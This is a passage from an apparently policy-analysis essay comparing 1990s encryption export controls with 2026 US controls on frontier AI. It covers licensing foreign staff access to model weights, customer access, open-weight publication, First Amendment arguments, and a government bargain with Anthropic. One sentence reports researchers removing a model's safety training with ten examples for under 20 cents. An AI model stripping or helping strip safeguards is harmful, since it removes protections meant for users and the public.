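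In the 1990s, firms with foreign customers weakened the product they sold, but they didn't stop developing encryption. If the government restricted only foreign access to frontier AI, American labs would most likely continue to train frontier models and sell foreigners a version that has more safeguards or is less capable, which would be cheaper than training a second model.

Chip controls could even work against a domestic slowdown. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some buyers headquartered in the United States. Chips that foreign buyers cannot get may go to American data centers instead, depending on how many chips Nvidia and its suppliers can make and how much power American sites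 have.

### Staff access to weights

Export law fits frontier AI best where an employee can copy the weights. At a hypothetical American lab, 200 people handle the weights of an unpublished model, and 60 of them are neither citizens nor permanent residents. BIS sends the lab a letter requiring a license before it releases the weights to any foreign person.

The other 140 keep working. Under the law, each of the 60 counts as a national of their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Suppose 45 of the 60 count as nationals of allied countries and receive licenses, and BIS denies licenses for the other 15.

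The lab must then decide what counts as a release. Under the 2016 BIS rule that Harvard Law Review cites, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. A cautious lab would still block the 60 from accessing the storage that holds the weights, because an investigator might not believe that they had never looked. If remote use is not an export, they could perhaps continue to send prompts to the running model, as customers do.

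In 1996 the Commerce Department expected to process an encryption license in about 40 days. If the lab's applications take as long, the first year's losses are as follows:

Waiting: 60 people × 40 days = 2,400 person-days

Refusals: 15 people × 325 days = 4,875 person-days

Total: 7,275 of 73,000 person-days, or about 10 percent

If the lab's output is proportional to the number of people working, a one-year project takes about six weeks longer. If BIS refuses all 60, the lab loses 30 percent of its staff time on the weights and the project takes about five months longer. The chips would keep running in both cases. The delay would be longer if one of the 60 were the only person who understood part of the system, and shorter if the lab could move foreign staff to work that did not need the weights.

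Under the encryption export controls of the 1990s, RSA hired abroad and opened its laboratory in Brisbane. An AI lab could not easily do the same, because it would need a license to send its weights to a foreign office, and an office that started from scratch would need its own computing cluster. But the lab's researchers could leave for a foreign competitor, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the movement of experts makes such controls largely ineffective over time.

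Controls on foreign staff would slow a lab's research more than any other use of export law, but the government might not maintain them for long. In June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement after two weeks. A government that wants better safeguards needs those researchers. It would have reason to refuse licenses to researchers from friendly countries only if its goal were to delay research.

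### Customer access

No court has decided whether using a running model counts as an export. If it does, the government can cut off foreign customers by letter. In June, Americans lost access too.

That effect on Americans would probably shrink with repetition. Netscape's lawyers warned against downloads of the 128-bit browser in 1995, but the company was offering them by the next summer. A lab that expected another order could likewise verify customers' nationality in advance and keep serving Americans. Foreigners would get around some of the checks, but officials in the 1990s accepted download sites with imperfect screening.

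Controls on customers may instead change the product. After the June order, Americans got the same stricter classifier as everyone else, much as many had once ended up with the international browser. If the government made foreign sales depend on particular safeguards, labs would probably also build them into the version they sold at home, unless American customers were willing to pay for one without them. This is the clearest way for export law to affect domestic AI products, though it would affect how labs release models, not how capable they make them.

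### Publication of weights and research

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, which is the problem that opponents of encryption controls described. A forum essay from February 2026, *The Open Weight Paradox*, compares controls on closed models to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Removing a published model's safeguards is also cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, though they did it through a company's paid service as well as on open weights.

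Under the present rules, published weights are not subject to export controls. The government could change that, as Clinton did for encryption software in 1996. BIS could then treat posting a model online as an export, because foreigners can download it.

The 1990s record suggests that export controls on published model weights would have a strong effect within the United States. The encryption rules led the Apache volunteers to remove code and helped keep encryption out of the browser source code Netscape published. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be at least as cautious, and legal risk would deter it more easily than it would deter an anonymous programmer on a mailing list. American companies would probably stop publishing any weights the controls covered. American researchers who rely on those weights would then have to use foreign models or do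 without.

Export law could not keep foreign models out of the United States, just as it never stopped Americans from importing encryption. Requiring a license to publish model weights would therefore slow the release of American open-weight models while Chinese ones remained available in the United States. It would not slow the companies that keep their weights private.

Even the encryption rules did not restrict printed code, and a government that tried to license research papers on AI training methods would probably lose in court, for the reasons the Justice Department's lawyers gave in 1978. A voluntary review like the NSA's might have some success, but the NSA had to persuade only a few dozen researchers, and AI has many thousands.

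### Speech claims for weights and for use

EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as restrictions on encryption. It says that people increasingly need these tools to express themselves, and that the government imposed the June order on one company without clear standards. Its point about standards closely follows the reasoning in Bernstein's case, where the judges objected to a licensing system that let officials refuse a license for almost any reason. But that reasoning applies only if the thing being licensed is speech.

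Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights, unlike source code, are not generally protected speech. People can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret without running the model or analyzing it with a computer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights.

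Rozenshtein disputes the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Junger's case with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein also considers whether model weights might deserve protection as scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, but argues that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

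Supporters of protection can answer that some scientists do study weights directly, with the help of computers, to learn how models work. A university group that published a model and a paper for that purpose could offer the kind of evidence that Bernstein collected from cryptographers. It would have a much stronger case than a company that published weights to attract customers. This difference matters because, under the Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling on gun files, a plaintiff must now show how the code is expressive, not just that it is code.

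Rozenshtein accepts two limits on his argument. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. The First Amendment could also apply if a rule stopped people from using a model at all. He notes that the government could not ban a video game, even though the game's object code is not speech. But most people use AI through a company's servers, so they could still use it if the government banned distributing weights.

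The June order stopped people from using a model, so the free speech case is stronger for users than for weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect the right to receive information, whatever its source, and on others that protect editorial choices. Barthold thinks the protection for editorial choices covers a company's choices of training data and safeguards. The Court applied that protection to social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, and Paradis (2024) draws on the same ruling to argue that laws aimed at language models raise urgent free speech questions.

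Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that users have no speech right to receive a model's output, because a model has no intentions and its output therefore isn't speech. Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, takes an intermediate position. He agrees that a model's answers are not protected speech in themselves, but he compares restricting a model to restricting loudspeakers. The First Amendment limits restrictions on loudspeakers because people use them to speak, though less strictly than it limits restrictions on speech itself.

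The Bernstein and Junger cases offer little help to a user, because each plaintiff wanted to publish source code. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who wants lawyers to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and find better cases. Ball also asks who outside the labs would have standing to sue. A court might have decided that question in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit if the government had not withdrawn the June order.

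Under current law, a court would probably protect research papers and human-written training code, and might protect weights in unusual circumstances. How it would treat users is hard to predict. National security would weigh heavily in any of these cases, as it did when Judge Richey ruled against Karn. A victory for publishers or users would have little bearing on a law that limited training.

### Two bargains

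In 1996 and again in 2026, the government gave companies permission in return for promises.

| | 1996 encryption offer | 2026 agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company got | Two years of 56-bit exports | An end to the license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What it promised | To build key recovery into its products | Early testing, reports on misuse, computing power for testers, and cooperation on future releases |
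| Who could take part | Any exporter | Anthropic |
| Where the terms appeared | A public regulation | Lutnick's letter and the company's statement, without full details |
| What happened without a deal | The company sold strong encryption at home and weaker encryption abroad | Anthropic offered the models to nobody, apart from the partners exempted on 26 June |

Anthropic had much less room to refuse than software companies had in the 1990s. A software company that disliked key recovery could keep its existing business, while Anthropic had already lost its newest products. The 2026 promises were also easier to keep. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked for outside testing before the government demanded anything, whereas a company that built key recovery risked losing sales because few customers wanted a third party to hold keys to their messages and calls.

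The 1996 bargain lasted only two years. Anthropic's promises on testing will probably last longer, because the company has its own reasons to keep them. Its promise to work with the government on future releases could become a constraint if officials used it to delay a model that Anthropic wanted to sell. Their ability to do so depends on the threat of another letter, which would weaken if a court ruled that remote use is not an export.

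Neither bargain limited what a company could develop or how fast it could build stronger products. In 1996 the government asked for an added feature, and in 2026 it asked for information and a say in release.

### What a lasting domestic slowdown would require

A government that wanted to slow American labs for years would need a law that applied to training itself, whoever did it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. A later president could reverse that order but would still need authority from Congress to license domestic training. The closest attempt at such a law for encryption, the House Intelligence Committee's 1997 bill, never reached the House floor. An AI bill might fare differently, because some of the companies it would regulate have asked for regulation.

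Limits on frontier AI development would be easier to enforce than encryption controls were. Nobody could have found every programmer writing a cipher at home, but a cluster that draws over 100 megawatts is hard to hide. Gomes proposes that AI chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size, so that inspectors could check how much computing each run used. Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would have to cooperate, and older chips without the feature would stay in use for years.

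A fixed limit on computing would also weaken over time. Suppose that Congress capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the number BIS used in its 2025 control on weights. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a lab could match today's 10²⁶-operation model after two years with an eighth of the computing:

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

By then a lab at the cap could build a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. The cap would slow progress by preventing larger runs, but Congress or an agency would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady. The cap might also slow progress in methods, since researchers test new methods on the same chips.

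The government would also need a way to decide which models are too dangerous and what to do about them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Just Security made the related point in June that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private letters to single companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration. Speed helps in an emergency, but a slowdown that lasts for years has to survive lawsuits, elections and a change of under secretary, and a letter without published reasons is poorly suited to that.

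Finally, the slowdown would need China's cooperation. If only American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could catch up in roughly the time they are now behind, and American officials would face growing pressure to give up the limits, as they did in 2000 when European exporters gained an advantage. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so an agreement between them would cover nearly everyone able to train a frontier model. The encryption controls never had that advantage, because a single programmer in Brisbane could undo them.
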